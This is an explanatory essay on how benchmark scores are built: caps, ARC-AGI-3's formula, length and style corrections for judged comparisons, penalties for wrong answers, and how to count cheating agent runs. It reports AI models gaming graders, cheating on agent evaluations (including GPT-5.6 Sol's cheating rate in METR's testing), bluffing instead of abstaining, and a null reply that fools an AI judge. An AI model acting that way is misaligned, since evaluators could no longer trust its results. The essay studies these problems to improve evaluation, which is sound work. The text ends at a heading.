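A random player scores 0 and an average human 1, but there is no upper limit. Agarwal and colleagues note that two learning methods, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*. In an average over 55 games, a 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, report a mean of 9,620% of human performance for their system and a median of 1,146%. The mean is more than eight times the median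 because a few games have very high scores.

One remedy was to cap each game's score at 1, so that only an agent that reaches at least human level on every game averages 1. Suppose one agent scores 1.2 on all 57 games, and another scores 20 on 51 of them and 0 on the other six. Their ordinary means are 1.2 and 17.9. With the cap, their means are 1.00 and 0.89.

Agarwal and colleagues propose nearly the same measure under the name *optimality gap*, which is the average amount by which results fall short of a target γ:

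optimality gap = average of max(γ − x, 0) = γ − average of min(x, γ).

The measure equals the target minus the capped mean, as the second expression shows. Agarwal and colleagues say that using it means treating improvements beyond the target as not very important, as when the aim is human-level play. They cite Agent57, an Atari-playing system, as an example of work with that aim.

An average human is a low bar in many games, so a cap at 1 would hide all the progress between an average player and a record holder. Fan and Xiao's system had a median of more than eleven times the human score, yet it beat the human world record in only 22 games, and they conclude that truly superhuman Atari play is still a long way off.

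The median, which many papers reported to avoid outliers, is also unreliable when it comes from only a few runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five learning methods 100 times each on Atari 100k, which has 26 games and allows only two to three hours of play per game. They found that a trustworthy median required about 50 to 100 runs, whereas most published results came from three or five. The interquartile mean had a much smaller error for the same number of runs. But it ignores the lowest quarter of the results, so it may not reflect complete failures on several games, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting the optimality gap alongside it.

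One number was not enough to rank the methods in their comparison on 55 games, because the order depended on the summary statistic. Newer methods tended to do better by the median and the interquartile mean but not by the optimality gap, apparently because they had become worse at the games on which they were still below human level.

A *performance profile* shows results without the need to choose a single cap. It plots, for each value τ, the share of results above τ. For scores that are never negative, the area under the curve up to c is the mean with a cap of c. System C's curve, for example, has a height of 1 up to a speedup of 1, and 0.6 from there to 4, so its mean with a cap of 3 is 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2. If one system's curve is above another's everywhere, its mean is higher with any cap. When Agarwal and colleagues plotted the Atari methods, many of the curves crossed. Rainbow appeared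 better than IQN below a normalised score of 2 and worse above it. Rainbow therefore has the higher mean with any cap up to twice the human level, while IQN may have the higher mean with a larger cap.

### The ARC-AGI-3 score, step by step

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Each game, which the paper calls an environment, has a series of increasingly hard levels. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number that people needed on their first attempt. The calculation also involves squaring, weighting and two caps.

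1. *Find the human reference.* About ten members of the public try each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who completed it by the number of actions and takes the median person's count, h. If four or five people finished, that is the third best.

2. *Score the level.* If the system completes the level in a actions, its efficiency is h/a. The benchmark squares this and limits the result. With a reference of 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 0.25 and one that takes 200 scores 0.01. Without the square, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which the paper considers too generous. A level that the system doesn't complete scores 0.

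3. *Cap the level at 1.15.* The paper gives the example of an AI that finds a 2-action exploit for a level that takes people 20. Its efficiency of 10 would overwhelm the rest of the game.

4. *Weight the levels.* Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, so the last of five levels contributes 5/15 of the game's score. The first level is a tutorial that even random play can sometimes solve. Scoring each level separately also keeps long levels from dominating. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than 5.

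5. *Cap the game.* A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If a system completes three of five levels at 1.15 each, the weighted average is (1 + 2 + 3) × 1.15 / 15 = 0.46. The three levels carry 6/15 of the weight, so the cap reduces the score to 0.40.

6. *Average the games.* Each game counts equally, and the total runs from 0% to 100%.

The paper's equation and the official scorer apply the level cap differently. The equation limits the efficiency and then squares it, min(1.15, h/a)², which allows up to 1.32. Han and colleagues give the official formula as min(1.15, (h/a)²), which stops at 1.15. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-WORLD*, give the same version and reproduced 1,296 level scores from published scorecards with it. The paper's own text also says that a level can earn at most 115%, so its equation is probably a slip. For a level with a human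 reference of 20 actions:

| Actions used | Efficiency h/a | Official scorer | Paper's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 1.15 | 1.32 |

Under the official rule, a system reaches the cap when it uses 6.7% fewer actions than the reference, while the equation would require 13% fewer. In the example with three completed levels, the equation would give a score of 0.53, which the game cap would still reduce to 0.40.

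#### The changes of April 2026

The level cap was originally 1.00, and the reference was the second-best human. ARC Prize changed both on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a reference based on the second-best run rewarded luck. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the reference on one level also could not get 100% for the game, even after beating it easily on every other level.

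The higher cap lets a surplus on some levels make up for a shortfall on others. Suppose a system reaches the cap on the first four of five levels but uses 20% more actions than the reference on the last, where it scores about 0.70. With a cap of 1.00, its score for the game is (10 + 3.5)/15 = 0.90. With a cap of 1.15, it is (11.5 + 3.5)/15 = 1.00. A score of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that a system matched the human reference on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

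ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. Old and new results are still hard to compare, because 15 of the 25 public games changed on the same day. When Courtis and colleagues audited public scorecards, they found two made with the old cap and games, and left both out of their main comparison.

#### Objections to the score

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, complains that the human reference is noisy, that squaring punishes below-human results for no good reason, and that the caps hide superhuman performance. The post calls the score close to a binary measure of whether a system matches humans.

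ARC Prize's own data support the complaint about noise. Only two of the twelve people who tried the public game sp80 completed its sixth and last level, so the reference for that level is the slower person's action count. The level accounts for 6/21 of the game's weight. Squaring amplifies errors in the reference, so a reference that is 20% too high makes every uncapped score on the level 44% too high.

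The score has been less binary than momom2 feared. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for that model between 17.5% and 62.7% under one standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning it used. But a middling score need not reflect middling efficiency, because under the game cap a system that plays at human level but completes only some of the levels also gets partial credit.

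A less visible limit is the action budget. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. According to the paper, this has a negligible effect on the score because a level completed that slowly would score at most 0.04. However, a system has to finish each level to reach the next, so stopping it also prevents it from scoring on later levels, which carry more weight. Han and colleagues tested looser limits on the 25 public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score rose by 4.4 points, from 47.3 to 51.7, when they allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game. That increase is not negligible, though the change in the time limit may account for part of it.

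### Placing a cap

The right cap depends on what the score is for. If improvement beyond some level no longer matters to the user, the cap belongs at that level. ARC Prize aims to measure whether AI learns as efficiently as people do, so a cap slightly above the human reference makes sense. For a program that runs overnight, the cap might be the speedup at which it reliably finishes by morning.

If the benchmark's purpose doesn't supply a number, a good cap for each task is the best result that an expert or an audited system has achieved on it, plus a margin for measurement noise. A single cap for all tasks is risky when some have much more room for improvement than others. In PERFOPT-Bench, the highest verified speedup was 23.5×, but on one task no system got past 1.3×. A common cap of 25× would work for the first task but would let an exploit on the second score almost twenty times the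 best honest result.

The next step is to work out how far one exploit could move the average. On 100 tasks with a typical honest speedup of 1.5× and a cap of 5×, it could add (5 − 1.5)/100 = 0.035. If the leading systems are likely to differ by 0.02, one exploit could change their ranking, so the benchmark needs a lower cap or more tasks.

The benchmark's designers can then recompute a set of trial results with the cap halved and doubled. If the same system leads each time, the exact cap matters little. If the leader changes, they should check where the curves cross in the performance profiles and publish the profiles with the score. They should fix the cap before any official results come in, because someone who has seen the results could choose a cap that makes a particular system win. If the cap has to change later, they should treat the new score as a new version and recompute the old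 results from the raw data where possible.

A cap is too low if many results reach it while the raw measurements still differ, as now happens on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports two set-ups for GPT-6 Astra. In the better one, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human reference on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. A level's score stops rising once the model uses 6.7% fewer actions than the reference, so most of that advantage doesn't affect the score. Han and colleagues scored 100.00 on the public games with Claude Opus 5, using 7,302 actions compared with 17,135 for the human reference. Another team's system had the same score, so Han and colleagues also report total actions to separate tied runs.

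Raising ARC-AGI-3's level cap wouldn't fix this on its own. The game cap would still limit every completed game to 100%, so the extra credit would only offset weak results on more levels. A designer who wants to measure superhuman efficiency would have to raise both caps or, more simply, publish the action counts as a second score. Losing this information may be acceptable if the only question is whether AI has reached human level, but the loss also affects what the score can predict, and that effect needs to be measured separately.

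A cap is too high if one task can still change the ranking. Leaving out each task in turn and ranking the systems again shows whether this happens. With a cap of 20 in the five-task example, B leads with an average of 4.8, but without task 5 it drops to last place with 1.0. With a cap of 3, B is last whichever task is left out. C's lead over A is less secure, because leaving out any of the three tasks on which C did well produces a tie at 2.0. Fixing this requires more tasks rather than a different cap, because C's lead comes from ordinary results on a very short benchmark.

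## Discounting length, style and slight preferences in judged comparisons

The quality of an answer to a request such as "explain this contract to my mother" can't be measured directly, as running time or the number of actions can. Benchmarks for open-ended tasks therefore usually ask a judge, either a person or an AI model, which of two answers is better. The designer then has to decide how much a narrow preference for the longer or better-formatted answer should count.

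### From verdicts to ratings

The simplest score is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a system wins. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

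Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compares many models with each other instead. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model a strength β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Leaderboards usually display them on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

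P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400)).

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, gives an example ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth at 1061. The 63-point gap means Pro has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−63/400)) = 59% chance of winning a comparison with Flash. Because first and tenth place are so close, a modest bias among voters can move a model several places.

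### How longer and more pleasing answers win

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much length affects win rates by adding one sentence to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. The same change in instructions raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 9.2% to 24.4%.

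Lists, headings and bold type also attract votes, though less than length does, and tone may matter too. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive and suspected that this helped their rankings. They extended the site's statistical correction to cover emoji and sentiment. But sentiment is only a rough proxy for flattery, since a model can praise a bad business plan in neutral prose.

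AI judges have other biases. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, so AlpacaEval randomises the order. Judges also favour their own answers. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large had a win rate of 45.5% when it was the judge, compared with 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus did, though it still ranked itself below both of them. More fundamentally, *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

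The most extreme case dates from 2024. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gives the same text in reply to every request. The text answers none of them, so human judges would give it a win rate of zero. The AI judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored it above the best verified models of the time:

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
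|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A null model, which gives the same text in answer to every prompt, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when its text merely praised itself. The text that succeeded confused the judge about which part of its input was the answer, a flaw that designers should look for when they test the grader. The result doesn't show how today's judges would do. It also shows a limit of length corrections, because AlpacaEval's correction compensated for the text's short length and raised the null model's score by almost ten points.

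### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They model the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as a sum of three terms:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and the value never exceeds 1. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

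The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty γ_x of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together.
2. Fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero and keep the other two.
4. Turn the remaining log-odds back into a probability for each instruction and average the 805 results.

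The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline gets 50% against itself, and if one model gets 70% against a second, the second gets 30%. Dividing the raw score by answer length would not preserve these properties.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game with a prompt. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. With it, the scores were 41.9% and 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues measure gameability as the standard deviation of a model's scores across three prompts, relative to the size of those scores. The correction reduced it from about 25% to 10%.

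The correction also improved agreement with human voters, raising the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. An older GPT-4 with short answers moved up 20 places in the corrected ranking, while several open models with long answers dropped eight. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

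A developer can game the length correction by cutting every weak answer down to a few characters. The regression then attributes the model's losses to the shortness of its answers and predicts many more wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

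A simpler correction, which averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, did much worse. The attack raised that score by 40.8 points, because a few good long answers can determine half of it.

### Slight wins and strong wins

The judge can also report how much better an answer is. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 requests from real conversations with chatbots. An AI judge works through a checklist for each request and compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's. The tested model earns 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The benchmark averages the model's scores against three baselines of different strength.

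A slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one, which limits the advantage of length. A strong win still counts however long the answer is. The default K is 500, and visitors to the leaderboard can change it or turn the rule off.

The rule can penalize longer answers even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose two models are equally good and each slightly wins half of the comparisons. If one of them always writes 600 characters more, its slight wins become ties while its slight losses still count as −0.5. Its average falls from 0 to −0.25. A developer can also exploit the rule's threshold by adding up to 500 characters without triggering it.

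Lin and colleagues tried several values of K and chose 500 because it gave the closest match to human ratings, but the gain was tiny. For the top six models, the correlation with Arena's ratings was 0.984 with or without the rule. For all 14 models compared, the correlation rose from 0.973 to 0.976 with the rule, while the rank correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974. These figures don't show that the rule made the benchmark more accurate.

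Llama-2-70B-chat and Llama-3-70B-Instruct both write answers of about 3,000 characters but rank 33rd and 5th, respectively, which Lin and colleagues cite as further evidence that length doesn't determine the results. The gap in rank rules out length as the main influence, but a judge could still give every long answer a small bonus.

Their results also show that correcting for length can leave larger problems unsolved. On AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tuned with a method called SimPO had a win rate of 40.5%, against 33.2% for the standard 70-billion-parameter version. Controlling for length widened the gap, with 44.7% for the smaller model and 34.4% for the larger. On WildBench, the larger model did better, with an average reward of 21 to the smaller one's 14 on a scale from −100 to 100. Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and the way it prompts its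 judge.

Arena-Hard-Auto gives extra weight to strong wins rather than removing credit from doubtful ones. Suppose a model slightly wins seven comparisons and badly loses three. Its plain win rate is 70%. If each bad loss counted as two ordinary ones, its win rate would fall to 7 / (7 + 6) = 54%, and with a weight of three it would fall to 44%. This weighting makes sense if a bad answer hurts the user more than a slightly better one helps.

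WildBench also counts a strong verdict twice as much as a slight one, so the two benchmarks differ mainly in how they treat length. Giving strong wins extra weight doesn't protect against a judge that strongly prefers long answers, and it increases the gain from any exploit that produces strong wins. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduces Arena-Hard-Auto, reports 98.6% agreement with Arena's rankings at $20 per evaluation. Lin and colleagues instead measured the correlation with Arena's ratings on hard English prompts and found 0.91 for the top six models.

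### Style control on Arena

Human voters also like long answers, so Arena needs a correction even though it has no AI judge. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, adds four features to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The features are the differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each is a relative difference,

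z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count),

which LMSYS then normalises. With answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the relative difference is 0.02. With 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% better odds of winning, which equals 43 points on the chess scale. That is about two-thirds of the gap between first and tenth place in the *Arena-Rank* example. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the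 answers containing them.

The correction changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o, stayed first. The ranking also depended on which features LMSYS controlled for. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone and to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone.

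Style control has since become part of the standard method. LMArena's code includes it, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, has a section on it. In August 2025, however, Arena's search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default, according to the *Leaderboard Changelog*, because style affected votes on search answers differently. The change was meant to apply while the team studied the difference.

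Arena has used the same technique to correct other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage. In May Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows developers to test several variants of a model privately before release, and these corrections don't address the effect of that testing.

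For AI agents, Arena now relies less on votes. A leaderboard it launched in June 2026 uses signs of how the work went, such as whether users download the files or express disapproval. These measures also have faults. One of them, steerability, originally gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it can judge.

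### One comparison under each rule

Suppose answer A has 3,000 characters and a bulleted list, and answer B has 2,000 characters of plain text. In one case the judge rates A slightly better, and in another much better. For the rules based on probabilities, suppose A's chance of winning is 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. A's extra length and its list each count as one unit of normalised difference.

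If φ = 0.5 in length-controlled AlpacaEval, the length term is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. A 60% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so subtracting the length term leaves about 0.02, or a 51% chance. With Arena's coefficients, subtracting 0.249 for length and 0.031 for lists leaves 0.13, or 53%.

| Rule | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 60% | 90% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 51% | 86% |
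| WildBench without the length rule | +0.5 | +1 |
| WildBench with K = 500 | 0 | +1 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | one win | more than one win |
| Arena, plain Bradley-Terry | 60% | 90% |
| Arena with style control | 53% | 87% |

Both regressions subtract the same amount of log-odds in the two cases, but this lowers A's win probability much more when the contest is close. WildBench's rule has a similar effect with much simpler arithmetic, and anyone can check it for a single pair of answers. The regressions need many comparisons to estimate their coefficients, but they can measure how much length matters rather than relying on an assumption.

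### When length is quality

One objection to discounting length is that longer answers are often better. A proof with its steps is more useful than a bare result, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. In the WildBench comparison, a model's average answer length correlated at 0.55 with its human rating.

The verbosity experiment gives the objection some support. After length control, GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers scored only 1.6 points higher than its standard ones, but its concise answers scored 8.1 points lower. The correction may have been incomplete, or the concise answers may have left out things that readers needed.

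LMSYS admits that its regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer may become both longer and more accurate, and the regression attributes some of the benefit of accuracy to length. A model that always explains its reasoning would therefore lose points it deserved. Arena admits the same problem with sentiment, since a positive tone may go together with good answers.

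Dubois and colleagues defend the correction by describing what is in effect a case of Goodhart's law. AlpacaEval's designers originally didn't correct for length because people also preferred longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, they saw systems exploit the AI judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. Agreement with Arena rose after the correction, which supports Dubois and colleagues' argument, but a small calculation shows that length can still raise a score.

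Suppose people's preference for one answer over another, in log-odds, is q + aL, where L is the extra length, a is the weight people give it and q covers everything else. The AI judge's preference is q + bL. Leaving length in the score produces an error of (b − a)L, while removing it produces an error of aL in the other direction. Removing length therefore brings the score closer to people's preferences only if b is more than twice a. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, removing length cuts the error per unit of length from 0.3 to 0.1. If b is 0.15 instead, removing length doubles the error from 0.05 to 0.1. AlpacaEval agreed better with people after it removed the effect of length, which suggests that its judge gave length more than twice the weight people do.

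On Arena, the judges are people, so b equals a if the goal is to predict their votes. Correcting for style then discards useful information, and makes sense only for someone who wants to know something else, such as which model is more often right. LMSYS publishes rankings with and without the correction, reasoning that style and substance are separate qualities and users may care about either. Lin and colleagues likewise let users choose K to suit their taste.

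LMSYS would like to settle the question with randomised trials. A benchmark designer can run a small one before choosing a correction. An editor pads 200 answers without adding information, and the judge compares each padded answer with its original, in random order. An unbiased judge should prefer the padded version no more than half the time. With 200 pairs the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a result of 60% would be clear evidence of bias. A second set of answers, lengthened with useful explanation, would show whether the correction also removes deserved credit.

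## Scoring guesses, abstentions and runs that cheated

An answer can earn undeserved credit through luck as well as length. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and a system can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at random on the other 40. It scores 60 if it leaves those blank and 70 on average if it guesses. Guessing also makes the score noisier, because the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 2.7.

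Deducting one point per error reverses the ranking. The guesser, with 70 right and 30 wrong, scores 40, while the system that abstains keeps its 60.

### Setting the penalty

Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A system that is right with probability p expects to earn

p − k(1 − p)

by answering, which is more than 0 only if p > k / (1 + k). If the designer wants systems to answer only when they are more than t confident, then t = k / (1 + k), which gives

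k = t / (1 − t).

The penalty is therefore 1/3 for a confidence level of 25%, 1 for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. With four options and a penalty of 1/3, a blind guess scores zero on average, and the guesser in the example scores 70 − 30/3 = 60. A system that can rule out two of the four options still benefits from guessing, because it is right half the time and gains an average of 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 0.33 points per question.

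If every system answers every question, a penalty for wrong answers doesn't affect the ranking. A system that answers a share p of the questions correctly scores (1 + k)p − k, where k is the penalty per wrong answer, so the ranking is the same as for plain accuracy. The penalty can change the order of two systems only if they abstain at different rates.

### Do benchmarks teach models to bluff?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading helps hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence, to persist. Some errors are unavoidable when a model first learns from a large body of text, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at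 that stage.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers want high benchmark scores. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention earns 0, while a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that sometimes abstains.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Instead, they want the main benchmarks to state a confidence level and the matching penalty in the instructions for each question. (They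 give the penalty for 75% confidence as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.)

If a benchmark doesn't state a confidence level for answering, a system has no basis for setting its caution, and the designer's unstated choice favours some systems over others. Once the level is stated, the best policy at any setting is to answer only when confidence exceeds it. An evaluator can check whether a system follows this policy by asking the same questions at several levels. At 75%, for example, at least three-quarters of its answers should be right.

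The argument rests on an incentive, and its main weakness is that Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which changing the scoring made a model hallucinate less. The size of the effect is therefore unknown. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude. It treats a trivial slip like a dangerous error, and it has no category for a biography with one false detail or a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn". Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that varies with the application and the user. They argue that a somewhat arbitrary penalty is still fair if everyone knows it in advance.

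Penalties for wrong answers also let a system raise its score without learning anything. If most of its answers are wrong, it can score higher by refusing every question.

### An index that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The models have no tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The index is

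100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so it runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers count as 0, like abstentions. The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 0.81 × 61 = 49% of the questions wrongly, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, although its accuracy was only 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, but the example shows why an index of this kind should be reported alongside plain accuracy.

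Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but scores 46, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. From these shares it is possible to work out how the two would score under other penalties if they gave the same answers:

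| Penalty | Matching confidence level | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 57 | 61 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

The leading model changes at a penalty of about 0.54. A model told about a higher penalty might answer fewer questions, so the gap in the bottom rows is probably too large. But the choice of penalty decides which model comes first, and the designer should base it on how much a wrong answer would harm the people who will use the system.

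### Three ways to count a run that cheated

An agent can also get credit by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the agent finds information that gives away the solution, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

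Once an evaluator has found such runs, it can count them as failures, discard them or let the credit stand. Each rule amounts to an assumption about how the system would have done without cheating. Suppose a system attempts N tasks, cheats on A of them and honestly solves S of the others. If h is the share of the A tasks that it could have solved honestly, its true success rate is

(S + hA) / N.

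Counting the runs as failures assumes that h is 0 and understates capability if the system cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes that the system could have solved every task on which cheating earned credit. Discarding them assumes that h equals the success rate on the remaining tasks, S / (N − A).

That last assumption is doubtful because systems don't cheat at random. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on 20 tasks and found that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. The two tasks on which no model tried to cheat were among the easiest. If a system cheats mostly on tasks it would have failed, discarding those runs leaves it with an easier test than its rivals had.

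### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, records how often the model succeeds, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a 10-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 10 hours itself.

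In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The three rules gave very different results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
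| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

The first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last would put it far ahead of both.

An example shows why the horizon moves so much. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4 over three doublings of length. If the odds shrink by the same factor with every doubling, they reach 1:1 after one and a half doublings, at 11.3 hours. If counting its cheating runs as successes raises its success rate on the 32-hour tasks to two in three, or odds of 2:1, the odds halve only once over three doublings. They then reach 1:1 after six doublings, at 256 hours, so changing the scoring of the long tasks alone makes the horizon more than 20 times longer.

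METR also has few long tasks with which to fit the curve. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks based on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

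### Testing the rules on 22 models

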